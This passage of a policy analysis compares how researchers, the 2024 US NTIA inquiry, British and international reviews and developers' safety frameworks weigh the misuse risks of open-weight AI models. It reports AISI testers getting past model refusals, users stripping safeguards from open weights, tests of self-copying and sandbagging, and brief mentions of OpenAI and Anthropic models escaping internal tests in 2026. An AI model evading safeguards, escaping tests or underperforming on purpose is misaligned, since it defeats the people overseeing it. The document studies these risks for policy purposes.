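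The paper's footnote on biology cited the RAND and OpenAI experiments as showing that language models did not significantly increase access to dangerous information. Brent and McKelvey and the virology test results have since called that conclusion into question. But the footnote also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle, and the Active Site laboratory trial supports that. None of these results isolates the effect of open weights.

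Hawkins's later count of variants made to depict real people has only strengthened the case for the NCII rating.

### Which harms other researchers list

Several later works also list the dangers of open models. Özcan and colleagues wrote theirs in July 2025 for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues followed in 2026, as did Harvard's Belfer Center with *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers AI in general but provides a useful contrast.

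| Work | Harms, in the order given | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Biology, cyber, voice-cloning scams, phishing, disinformation, NCII, CSAM | Seven earlier studies |
| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | New pathogens, automated cyberattacks | Expert consensus about future models |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | CSAM, text models modified for malicious tasks | Modified models already in circulation |
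| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | Cyber offence, biology, persuasion, loss of control | Tampering experiments and reviews by expert panels |
| Belfer Center, 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical terrorism | Current evidence, hypothetical scenarios and nine testable predictions |
| CSIS, 2026 | Propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses | Terrorists' aims and existing uses of AI |

Biology comes first in the lists from 2024 and 2025, and cyber comes first in two of those from 2026. That fits the growth of AI hacking, but the sample is tiny, and the works are not independent because Stephen Casper co-wrote two of them and gave feedback on a third.

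The kind of evidence researchers start from predicts which risks they list first better than the publication date does. Those who start from what people have already done with AI tend to begin with abuse images or propaganda, while those who start from what a future model might allow begin with pathogens or cyberattacks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, takes the first approach and argues that many feared uses of AI by terrorists remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. This preference is a reason to doubt that they will engineer exotic viruses, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk from open models, which are themselves becoming cheap and easy to adapt.

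Evidence can support different conclusions even within one category. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biology, one from the US National Academies that concentrated on specialised tools, such as those for designing proteins, and one from RAND that concentrated on chatbots. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but RAND's report conveyed much more urgency. A government could reasonably have read the National Academies report as advice to keep watching and RAND's as advice to act.

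### The industry letter of July 2026

The demand for evidence became a lobbying position on 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3 launched. Fortune (2026) reported that a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* that day. Amodei answered it three days later.

Nvidia and the other signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. In their view, open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

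The letter discusses only one misuse, cyberattack, for which the defensive argument is strongest. It doesn't mention biological weapons or abuse imagery. It cites no studies and relies mainly on a comparison with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Tse and colleagues also note that a repaired open model helps only if downstream developers adopt it. The same is true of open-source software, but someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards will never install the repair.

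The coalition grew quickly. Park counted 25 signatories at the launch in *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*, with neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among them. Willison (2026) put the number at 235 in early August in *Open letters about AI development* and described OpenAI as a later signer. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

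Many signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to organisations that run their own models, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent them computing power. Hugging Face and Together AI host open models, and Meta and Mistral have published them. DoorDash and Uber can save money by using open models, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that do the same. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have promoted openness for decades as part of their mission. OpenAI's interest is less obvious, because it mostly sells closed models. Fortune (2026) questioned whether the leading AI companies' support was genuine.

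Companies on the other side have money at stake too. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described Chinese developers as threatening to turn America's best-known models into expensive niche products. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* complained that many commentators have an incentive to play down what open models can do, though Interconnects had itself signed the letter. The academic case isn't entirely separate from the industry's. Six of the 25 people who wrote the 2024 paper did so in a personal capacity but worked at GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta or Mozilla, all of which later signed the letter.

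Some supporters of open weights were also concerned about AI's dangers. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international efforts to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. According to Willison, they were worried about AI speeding up AI research under intense competition.

### The burden of proof

The main objection to waiting for demonstrated harm is that the proof would come too late, after the weights were public. Özcan and colleagues accept that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. They write that without testing beforehand, people may learn that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They would therefore open a model only when there is credible evidence that its developer can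 manage the risks.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that analysts have not anticipated many of the catastrophic harms that advanced AI might cause. This is a problem for the six-step test, which begins by naming a threat. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out risks nobody has thought of.

Defenders of open release can answer that few general-purpose inventions would have reached the public if an irreversible release and an imaginable disaster were enough to justify a ban. Fuzzing tools help criminals find software flaws, Photoshop helps them fake nudes, and nobody can recall every copy of either. The Combating Terrorism Center traces the rise of modern terrorism partly to dynamite and partly to the telegraph and faster printing presses, which spread news of attacks. No inventor in the 1840s could have proved that the telegraph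 would never help a terrorist.

That answer defeats an argument based only on possible harm, but it is less effective against specific evidence that a model can do something very dangerous. Photoshop can be copied freely, but it can't start an epidemic. Dynamite kills people, but it has to be made in factories, which governments can license. A model that could guide someone to a pandemic virus could be copied freely and could also lead to an enormous number of deaths, a combination that none of these older technologies had.

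A calculation with invented figures shows how wide the gap is between a possible danger and a proven one. Suppose publishing a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might enable a disaster costing $500 billion. A test would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would cost $1 billion of the benefits.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected value of publishing now | Expected value of testing first |
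|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $9.5 billion | $9.0 billion |

If the chance of disaster is 1%, testing first is much better, although publishing at once would still do more good than harm on average. At 0.1%, the test isn't worth the delay. The two options are equal at about 0.2%. A regulator who demands proof of harm will sometimes skip a test that is well worth the delay, but regulators would delay nearly everything if they acted on any conceivable disaster. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a fraction of a percent, so in practice the decision often depends on what a government does by default when evidence is missing.

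Part of the evidence is missing because developers have not looked for it. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one satisfied all four evaluation approaches the paper proposes for open weights, and most satisfied none. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found that only OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Still, a company that doesn't test its model is in a weak position to argue that nobody has shown it to be dangerous.

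This suggests dividing the burden of proof. Developers can test a model for specific dangers before release, with its safeguards removed, though they can't prove that it will never do harm. Those who want to restrict the model can then be expected to show that the results matter. In a similar proposal, Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and only light checks for a model well below them. They would also set a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a skilled team can strip an open model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else.

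Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows that an open developer can delay publishing weights without abandoning publication. The company cited the risk of misuse when it gave the model to vetted security partners first. It then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

People disagree more about what to do with a model that fails its tests. An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argues that the United States should outlaw such models even though copies would survive. Most people get large models from hosting sites or cloud companies, which American law can reach, and a ban would push the models onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would avoid them. But unless the ban took effect before the weights were public, it would inconvenience those companies, which are not the danger, more than it would stop a determined attacker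 with a saved copy. For developers beyond the reach of American law, the article recommends cooperation with China against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

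## What the 2024 US inquiry weighed

In 2024 the US government examined whether the evidence justified restricting open weights, using much the same test of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had proposed. Officials concluded in July that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but they did not rule them out later. They put chemical and biological weapons first among the harms but found the clearest marginal risk in abuse imagery.

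### The mandate

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with a broad list of dangers that includes fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and risks to national security. Its list of pressing security risks is narrower and begins with biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

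Biden asked for a study of open weights, but only for "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or would do so after easy modification. The definition gives three examples of such tasks:

1. making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
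2. enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically
3. evading human control through deception or concealment

The examples do not include disinformation or abuse imagery, although the list is open-ended. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, because people can easily remove them, as Paul Scharre explained in 2023 for CNAS, a Washington security think tank.

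Biology also had its own reporting threshold. According to Longterm Wiki, the rules applied to general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but to biological models from 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times fewer. Neither of the other two dangers in the definition had a separate threshold, so this is good evidence that the White House took biology especially seriously. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because the lower threshold covered models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, not chatbots, and it required reporting but did not limit release.

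Biden assigned the study to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The agency asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its findings in July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report drew mostly on the comments and published research, and described no tests by the agency.

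NTIA added two conditions to the usual definition of marginal risk. Large models had to increase harm compared with smaller ones, and future releases had to add to what existing open models already made possible. The second condition mattered most for any policy of restriction.

### Where each harm appears

NTIA grouped the risks and benefits under public safety, geopolitics, society, and competition and research, and briefly discussed uncertainty. The lengths below are rough word counts of the passages on each risk.

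| Harm | Heading | Length | Conclusion in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Public safety | 600 | No uplift over the internet yet, but future models might provide it |
| Offensive cyber operations | Public safety | 500 | Unclear |
| Use by rival states | Geopolitics | 800 | Unknown |
| Abuse imagery | Society | 600 | Higher marginal risk |
| Political deepfakes, disinformation and misinformation | Society | 1,000 | Mixed evidence |
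| Discrimination | Society | 250 | More research needed |
| Loss of control | An endnote | 150 | Too early to discuss |

CBRN weapons come first in NTIA's report, but they also come first in the executive order's definition, so their position is weak evidence of how NTIA ranked the risks. Deceptive content gets the most space, and CBRN weapons get about as much as abuse imagery. Length may also be a poor guide to NTIA's ranking, because NTIA noted that other reports under the same order covered some of these topics more fully.

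Two of the five signs that a harm was given weight are missing for every harm, because the agency ran no tests and did not change any release. The only threshold is an illustrative one in the appendix, and it concerns weapons.

In the policy chapters, NTIA's first example in the case for restricting weights was that biological weapons might be harder to produce if the public had no access to models trained on biological data. The agency also asked for research into CBRN risks, "in particular, bio risks". Biological risk therefore seems to have been its leading example of a danger that might justify restriction later.

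### What the agency concluded about each harm

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped with CBRN tasks more than information on the internet did. The only endnote to this sweeping claim gives a possible counterexample, the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The agency cited RAND's study of attack planning elsewhere in the passage, but also warned that earlier evaluations might not cover every relevant model. It thought the danger might grow if developers trained models on confidential or specially selected data, or greatly improved their reasoning. It also doubted that information was the main obstacle.

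The agency separately considered biological design tools, which help scientists design DNA sequences or new organisms. These tools might create new knowledge, whereas a chatbot mostly passes on existing knowledge. Many of them were too small to meet the order's definition, but NTIA argued that a sufficiently capable one should be discussed alongside the larger models.

For cyberattacks, NTIA thought open models might only continue an old trend, because free hacking tools had been spreading for years. It expected that help with phishing and similar deception might be the largest added risk in the near term. That forecast has looked outdated since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The agency listed cyber defence first among the public-safety benefits of open weights but listed no similar benefit for defence against biological weapons.

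Abuse imagery is the only harm for which NTIA concluded, with little hedging, that open models increased the risk compared with both closed models and older technology. It warned that people could produce enough of these images to overwhelm the police and platforms' safety teams. The agency acknowledged that closed models also contribute. The fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

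But the image models responsible were too small to count as dual-use foundation models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million parameters, and no open image generator of the time had more than 10 billion, the cut-off that NTIA applied. The restriction under discussion, a government ban on publishing models above that size, would therefore not have applied to the models that caused the best-supported harm in the inquiry.

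NTIA recognised that size is also a poor guide to danger in language models. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, but only the Llama 2 model was large enough to meet the definition.

The evidence on disinformation was mixed, partly because spreading a falsehood may be harder than writing it. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the primary, but the recording was made with a closed model. Indian politicians used open models to make synthetic videos that addressed voters by name, and at least some accounts after the election found that these had not caused the confusion people feared. NTIA concluded that current open models might not make the problem of political deepfakes substantially worse, given what closed models could already do.

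NTIA worried that rival states could build military systems on open American models and so get around US limits on chip exports. It did not know how much difference this would make. It assumed that American open models were ahead of most foreign ones. That was reasonable in 2024, but Chinese developers now publish the leading open models.

Loss of control is one of the order's three examples, but NTIA dealt with it in an endnote. The agency thought it could not yet discuss the danger meaningfully because the AI agents of 2024 could not carry out complex, open-ended tasks by themselves. An inquiry could hardly give that reason again after the escapes from testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

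### What the commenters stressed

NTIA quoted many of the 332 comments in its endnotes but did not publish a tally of the harms they raised. The table shows a small sample of eight comments. It reflects the agency's choice of quotations, and the commenters may have stressed other harms in passages NTIA did not quote.

| Commenter | Type | Concern quoted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company | State-backed hackers |
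| Google | Company | Deepfake images, disinformation, malicious services |
| Databricks | Company | The damage that restriction would do to science, competition and productivity |
| Thorn | Child-safety non-profit | CSAM, sexual extortion of children, bullying |
| Access Now | Digital rights group | Disinformation, harmful images, abusive language |
| American Civil Liberties Union and two partners | Civil society | Civil rights, safety, access to opportunity |
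| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Biosecurity centre | Models with biological capabilities |
| Center for a New American Security | Security think tank | Chinese laboratories' use of Llama's design |

Most of these organisations stressed a harm close to their own work, and only the biosecurity centre put biology first. The sample is far too small to show what most commenters feared, but it suggests that any count would depend heavily on who chose to write in.

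The Johns Hopkins centre made the most specific argument about biology. It argued that other people can restore a dangerous capability that a developer has left out of an open model. Its example was Evo, an open model trained on DNA. Less than a month after Evo's release, somebody had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The example shows how quickly users can extend such a model, but it does not show that anyone did harm with it. The centre also objected that no study had measured how much a model trained deliberately on virology papers would help someone make a weapon, so the finding of no uplift did not cover the models that worried it most.

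Even so, Johns Hopkins asked the government to prepare export controls for use if open models became dangerous enough, not to impose restrictions immediately. It also accepted marginal risk as the right measure, as did Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and several civil-society groups with no commercial interest in the test. Meta and Microsoft did have such an interest, because they had published open models and existing evidence could seldom satisfy the test. In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), one of the civil-society groups, the Open Technology Institute, welcomed the agency's account of the benefits of openness.

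### Why the agency recommended monitoring

NTIA compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It thought restriction would slow research, including research on safety, and might drive investment and skilled people to other countries. The risks would remain if foreign developers kept publishing weights. Some commenters added that the US Constitution might protect the publication of weights as speech.

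Restricting open weights would also have reduced the evidence available, because outside researchers learn about models by examining them. Promoting openness would have left the government less able to notice a new biological or cyber threat. NTIA therefore recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible actions included limits on open weights, controls on dangerous materials, better email filters and support for victims.

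In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented the recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. The full report is more cautious. It supports publication for now but does not conclude that the benefits of open weights exceed the risks.

An appendix shows how monitoring might lead to restriction, with the making of a weapon as its example. Officials would ask how much education someone needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. Each question has four possible answers, which gives sixteen combinations:

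- In eleven, the options include restricting open weights and access to closed models.
- In two of those eleven, this is the only option. They are the cases in which someone without a postgraduate degree could make a weapon from heavily regulated materials.
- If the work still requires a specialised doctorate, restricting models is never an option.

NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not as a policy proposal. The grid would not cover trained but disgruntled virologists, who worry many biosecurity experts more than novices do.

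Monitoring can prevent harm only if officials see a danger before it reaches open models. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might otherwise arrive after the weights were public. It proposed testing the best closed models as an early warning and measuring the "policymaking runway", the time open models take to catch up. Most commenters who estimated this lag in 2024 put it between six and 18 months. By July 2026, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills, which leaves little time to pass a law.

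The plan also needed officials who could do the monitoring, but NTIA wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to track and respond to many of these risks. President Trump revoked the order less than six months after the agency published its advice.

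## What British and international assessments weighed

The 2024 US inquiry recommended monitoring open weights. Most British and international bodies that have studied the question since 2023 had the narrower task of describing the evidence and leaving policy to governments. They tend to put abuse, fraud or cyberattacks ahead of biological weapons, although the UK government's tests have produced some of the strongest public evidence on biological risks.

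### Britain around the Bletchley summit

In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published a discussion paper called *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*. The paper divided misuse into dual-use science (research that could also help someone make a weapon), cyberattacks and disinformation, in that order. The order suggests that officials already took biology and chemistry seriously, but because the list covers advanced AI in general, we can't tell from it which harm they thought releasing model weights would make worse.

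The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee dealt with open models more directly in *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024). The committee thought the most immediate security problem was that language models make existing crimes easier and cheaper. It asked the government to strengthen defences against cyber attacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorism and disinformation. It thought a catastrophe killing thousands of people in Britain was unlikely within three years, but would not rule one out as models improved and open ones spread. No such catastrophe has happened so far, though the three years do not end until February 2027.

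The peers judged that banning open models would be disproportionate and probably ineffective. They wanted AISI to review whether it was safe to publish the weights, code and training data of some types of model. They therefore connected openness with very large disasters, but not with biology in particular.

### Two international reviews

The Bletchley summit also led to a shared review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, and to its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who had argued that evidence of marginal risk was mostly missing, helped write both reports, as did Elizabeth Seger, who had argued that some future models would be too risky to publish. The reports' statements on openness are probably a compromise between people who had disagreed in print.

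The 2025 review's section on open weights lists misuse to discover new chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and create deepfake sexual abuse material and political fake news. It cites early studies indicating that 2023 chatbots did not significantly raise biosecurity risks, and several other studies showing that the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. NTIA had reached much the same conclusions six months earlier.

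Özcan and colleagues cite the 2025 review's chapter on open models and then describe a broad consensus about future dangers "ranging from novel pathogen creation to automated cyberattacks". That sentence omits abuse imagery, the risk for which the chapter had the best evidence. This is partly because they were writing about future models, but a reader who knew the chapter only through their paper would think it mainly concerned pathogens and hacking.

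The 2026 review has a narrower scope. Its writers confined it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first review had covered. Its section on open weights singles out no harm and refers to misuse in general. The more specific links are elsewhere. The discussion of fake and abusive content gives three reasons why open models make such material harder to control:

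- Users can bypass the filters that stop a model from producing it.
- Skilled users can strip out watermarks that identify a picture as synthetic.
- Investigators have more trouble tracing a picture to the person who made it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools, which are specialised scientific tools rather than chatbots, have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools therefore has high potential for misuse and is fully open. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed have any safeguards. These figures are good evidence that openness matters in biology, but they add little to the case against publishing language models, because withholding the next chatbot would leave all of these tools available.

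The reviews shift slightly away from biology in how much space they give each risk. The figures below count the pages in the main section on each risk.

| Risk | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content, abuse imagery and fraud | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation of opinion | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | 7 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |

The first four rows cover deliberate misuse and take up 26 pages in each review. Biological and chemical attacks got the most pages of any misuse in 2025 but tied for the most in 2026. Among the misuses, both reviews discuss fake content first and biological attacks last. This order seems to run roughly from harms with many known victims to harms that are still mostly feared. Length is a crude measure, however, and these sections are about AI in general.

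### What AISI measured

NTIA ran no tests, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on more than 30 leading models released up to October 2025.

| Skill | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts with doctorates (2022) | Up to 60% above them |
| Fixing failed laboratory work | First model to beat experts (mid-2024) | Almost 90% above them |
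| Cyber tasks for a beginner in the profession | Under 9% completed (late 2023) | 50% completed |
| Software tasks that take an expert an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed |
| Simplified steps towards self-copying | Under 5% completed (early 2023) | Over 60% completed |

The biology percentages are relative to the experts' scores, which were low because AISI made the questions hard. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%.

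AISI also tested whether models helped non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Participants used either a leading model or the internet alone. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a statistical margin of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. The studies of 2023 and early 2024 found no effect as clear as this.

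AISI also reports that novices have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rate for novices without a model, and keener participants may have both asked more questions and been more likely to succeed anyway. The Active Site trial compared novices with and without a model and found no significant benefit, so AISI's results are better evidence that models provide useful knowledge than that they provide practical laboratory skill.

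In 2025, AISI tested the first model to complete an expert-level cyber task, and the length of tasks that models could finish was doubling about every eight months. Models still struggled with multi-stage attacks then, but Kimi K3's simulated network attack in July 2026 showed that this limitation had not lasted.

The tests of self-copying covered skills such as passing a bank's identity checks and renting computing power. Models were good at obtaining money and computing power but weak at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. AISI also searched more than 2,700 of its test records for models that deliberately underperformed without being told to, and found none. The tests produced no evidence that a model had tried to escape, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of internal tests the following summer.

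### Why safeguards make biology a special case

Work on safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies an argument about open weights that doesn't depend on how many people a weapon could kill. AISI's testers found a way around the refusals of every system they examined, though some took much more effort than others. For biological requests, an expert needed about ten minutes to get past one model's refusals, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a newly invented method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. Other kinds of request were often easier to get through because companies had put much less effort into blocking them.

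Users can remove such protection once a model's weights are published. If bypassing a hosted model's safeguards takes seven hours for biological questions but only minutes for hacking, a comparable open model saves a bioterrorist much more effort than it saves a hacker. Compared with well-guarded closed models, open weights may therefore add more risk in biology than in cyber, even if the models are equally good at both.

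This argument has limits. Some closed systems were about as easy to break as open ones, and an attacker will choose the weakest one. The answers an attacker gets may also be wrong or too hard for a beginner to use. The comparison would change if companies guarded against hacking as carefully as they guard against biological misuse.

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to hold for ever, since the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. It hopes they will create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but criminals can't easily use it. The length of that period depends largely on how soon open models catch up. Using other organisations' data, AISI estimated that open models lag by four months on a broad index of benchmarks and by no more than eight on tests of long tasks. It suggested that developers behind the leaders may tune their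 models to well-known benchmarks, which would make them look closer than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* used a different index and put the lag at about a year. AISI's cyber study of July 2026 measured a lag of four to seven months. A government that planned around the longest estimate could have only a third of the time it expected.

### The United Nations and the security institutes

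The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes from 40 experts on a body that the General Assembly created in 2025. They serve in a personal capacity and don't speak for the UN. Their summary of present harms begins with AI-generated CSAM and sexual deepfakes, followed by chatbots that reinforce users' false beliefs, then misleading persuasion and cyberattacks. Biotechnology appears only in a list of what novices might do with future systems, fifth of six items, after fraud, social engineering, cybersecurity and disinformation.

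The summary doesn't attribute any of these harms to open weights. The problem it describes is closer to too little access, because most countries depend on systems that they can't build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. Open weights are a partial remedy, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called "responsible openness" essential in a foreword to the 2026 international review. NTIA had considered mainly the benefits of openness to American research and competition. For countries without a leading developer, withholding weights has the further disadvantage of leaving them dependent on a few foreign companies. The panel plans a fuller assessment in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

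Disarmament researchers ask who might obtain a model. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examines the growing risk that open AI will spread among malicious non-state groups, and why policy has not kept pace. UNIDIR's earlier *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) set out a wider research project with two case studies, one on converting commercial drones into autonomous weapons and the other on malicious uses of open language models. The project's second phase examines whether existing tools such as export controls could help.

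Those tools are poorly suited to open weights. An export licence works when a seller ships something to a known buyer, but a developer who publishes weights has no list of buyers and makes no later shipment that a government could stop. Controls would have to apply before publication, or to the chips used to run the models. The approach also does not follow the usual ranking of harms, since keeping a model from an armed group would limit the group's propaganda and hacking as well as any biological plans.

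Two other security institutes put everyday misuse ahead of biology. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists influence operations, cyberattacks and the development of weapons, in that order, as misuses of civilian AI. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from a London defence think tank, is mainly about crime. It cites a Google report on criminals preparing a mass attack with a previously unknown software flaw and a program probably written with AI's help. That case shows criminals' interest in AI but doesn't establish that they used an open model. The commentary in effect accepts that open models will be available, and recommends that the British government clarify how its investigatory powers apply to them before criminal use becomes routine.

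### How the assessments differ from the US inquiry

| Assessment | Misuse put first | Own tests | Advice on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee, 2024 | Cyberattacks | None | No ban; review the safety of some releases |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Fake content that harms individuals | None | None |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Fake content and crime | None | Evaluate the risks before release |
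| AISI's trends report | Cyber in the summary, chemistry and biology in the body | Yes | None |
| UN panel, 2026 | Sexual abuse imagery | None | None |

None of these bodies set a threshold for any harm, whereas NTIA sketched one for weapons, and none changed a release. But the 2026 international review reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. A changed release is the strongest of the five signs, and here the reason was biological risk, though this evidence mostly concerns hosted models.

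The international reviews differ most from the US inquiry on loss of control. They give it more pages than any single misuse, while NTIA covered it only in an endnote. They link it only loosely to openness, mainly through the concern that a flaw in a published model, such as a learned ability to fool monitoring systems, would spread to every product built on that model.

Most of these assessments give more room to abuse imagery and fraud than developers' documents do. Only one of the twelve company policies that METR compared names child sexual exploitation, but the Lords committee, both international reviews and the UN panel all treat abuse imagery as a main concern. The difference is smaller for cyber risks, because nearly every developer already covers them. AISI is the exception among the public bodies, and its choice of subjects looks much more like a company's than a parliament's. Its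 six listed areas of testing include neither abuse imagery nor fraud, probably because it concentrates on language models and national security.

None of the assessments recommends withholding weights because of biological risks alone. The mandates of the international reviews and the UN panel rule out recommending particular policies, so the lack of a recommendation is weak evidence of what their members think. The Lords committee was free to propose a ban and rejected one. The 2026 review comes closest to a condition on release. It states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should not publish weights without evaluating the risks, including what happens after someone has fine-tuned the model and removed its protections. That condition would apply equally to a model that posed only cyber risks. The review's example of a defence against AI-assisted biological attacks is screening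 DNA orders, not withholding weights.

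## Which risks developers' safety frameworks track

Unlike the British and international bodies, several large AI companies have set thresholds for particular harms, in documents usually called safety frameworks. Each developer states in advance which dangerous abilities would lead it to add protections to a model or withhold it.

### From category to release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how a framework works. For biological and chemical weapons, the steps run as follows:

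1. OpenAI makes the ability to help with such weapons a tracked category, so it tests every leading model for it.
2. It sets capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or could make a biological weapon by itself when connected to the right equipment.
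3. It sets the safeguards for each threshold. A High model needs protection against misuse before release and protection of its weights against theft. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough.
4. An internal group of leaders reviews the tests and safeguards and recommends a decision. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

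OpenAI tracks a category of AI capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm that is severe, that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and that is either immediate or irreparable. OpenAI defines "severe" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threshold in California's law is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI's definition covers far fewer harms.

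### Why a threshold can rule out open weights

OpenAI's framework does not forbid publishing weights, and it treats publication as a change that may call for new tests. But it suggests three ways to argue that a model with High capability is safe from malicious users: the model reliably refuses harmful requests, monitors catch abusers in time, or only trustworthy people have access. All three depend on control of the model, so none works once the weights are public.

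The security rule is a more direct obstacle to open release. Once a model reaches the High level in any tracked category, OpenAI has to guard its weights against theft, which would be pointless if it also released them. In one category, the ability to speed up AI research, the High level requires only this safeguard and no protection against misuse. That category could therefore still stop an open release.

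Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has much the same effect. If a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to filter requests and answers, exempt only trusted users, and protect the weights against theft. It could not keep any of these promises if it released the model's weights.

A developer has two possible ways around such a threshold. The first is to try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that the model never reaches the threshold. OpenAI's testers would then have to fine-tune the model before judging it, because outsiders might put the knowledge back, as somebody did with the DNA model Evo. The second is to relax safeguards because a rival has released an equally capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it does not meaningfully raise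 the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. If the rival has already published its weights, a second open model could hardly meet the last condition.

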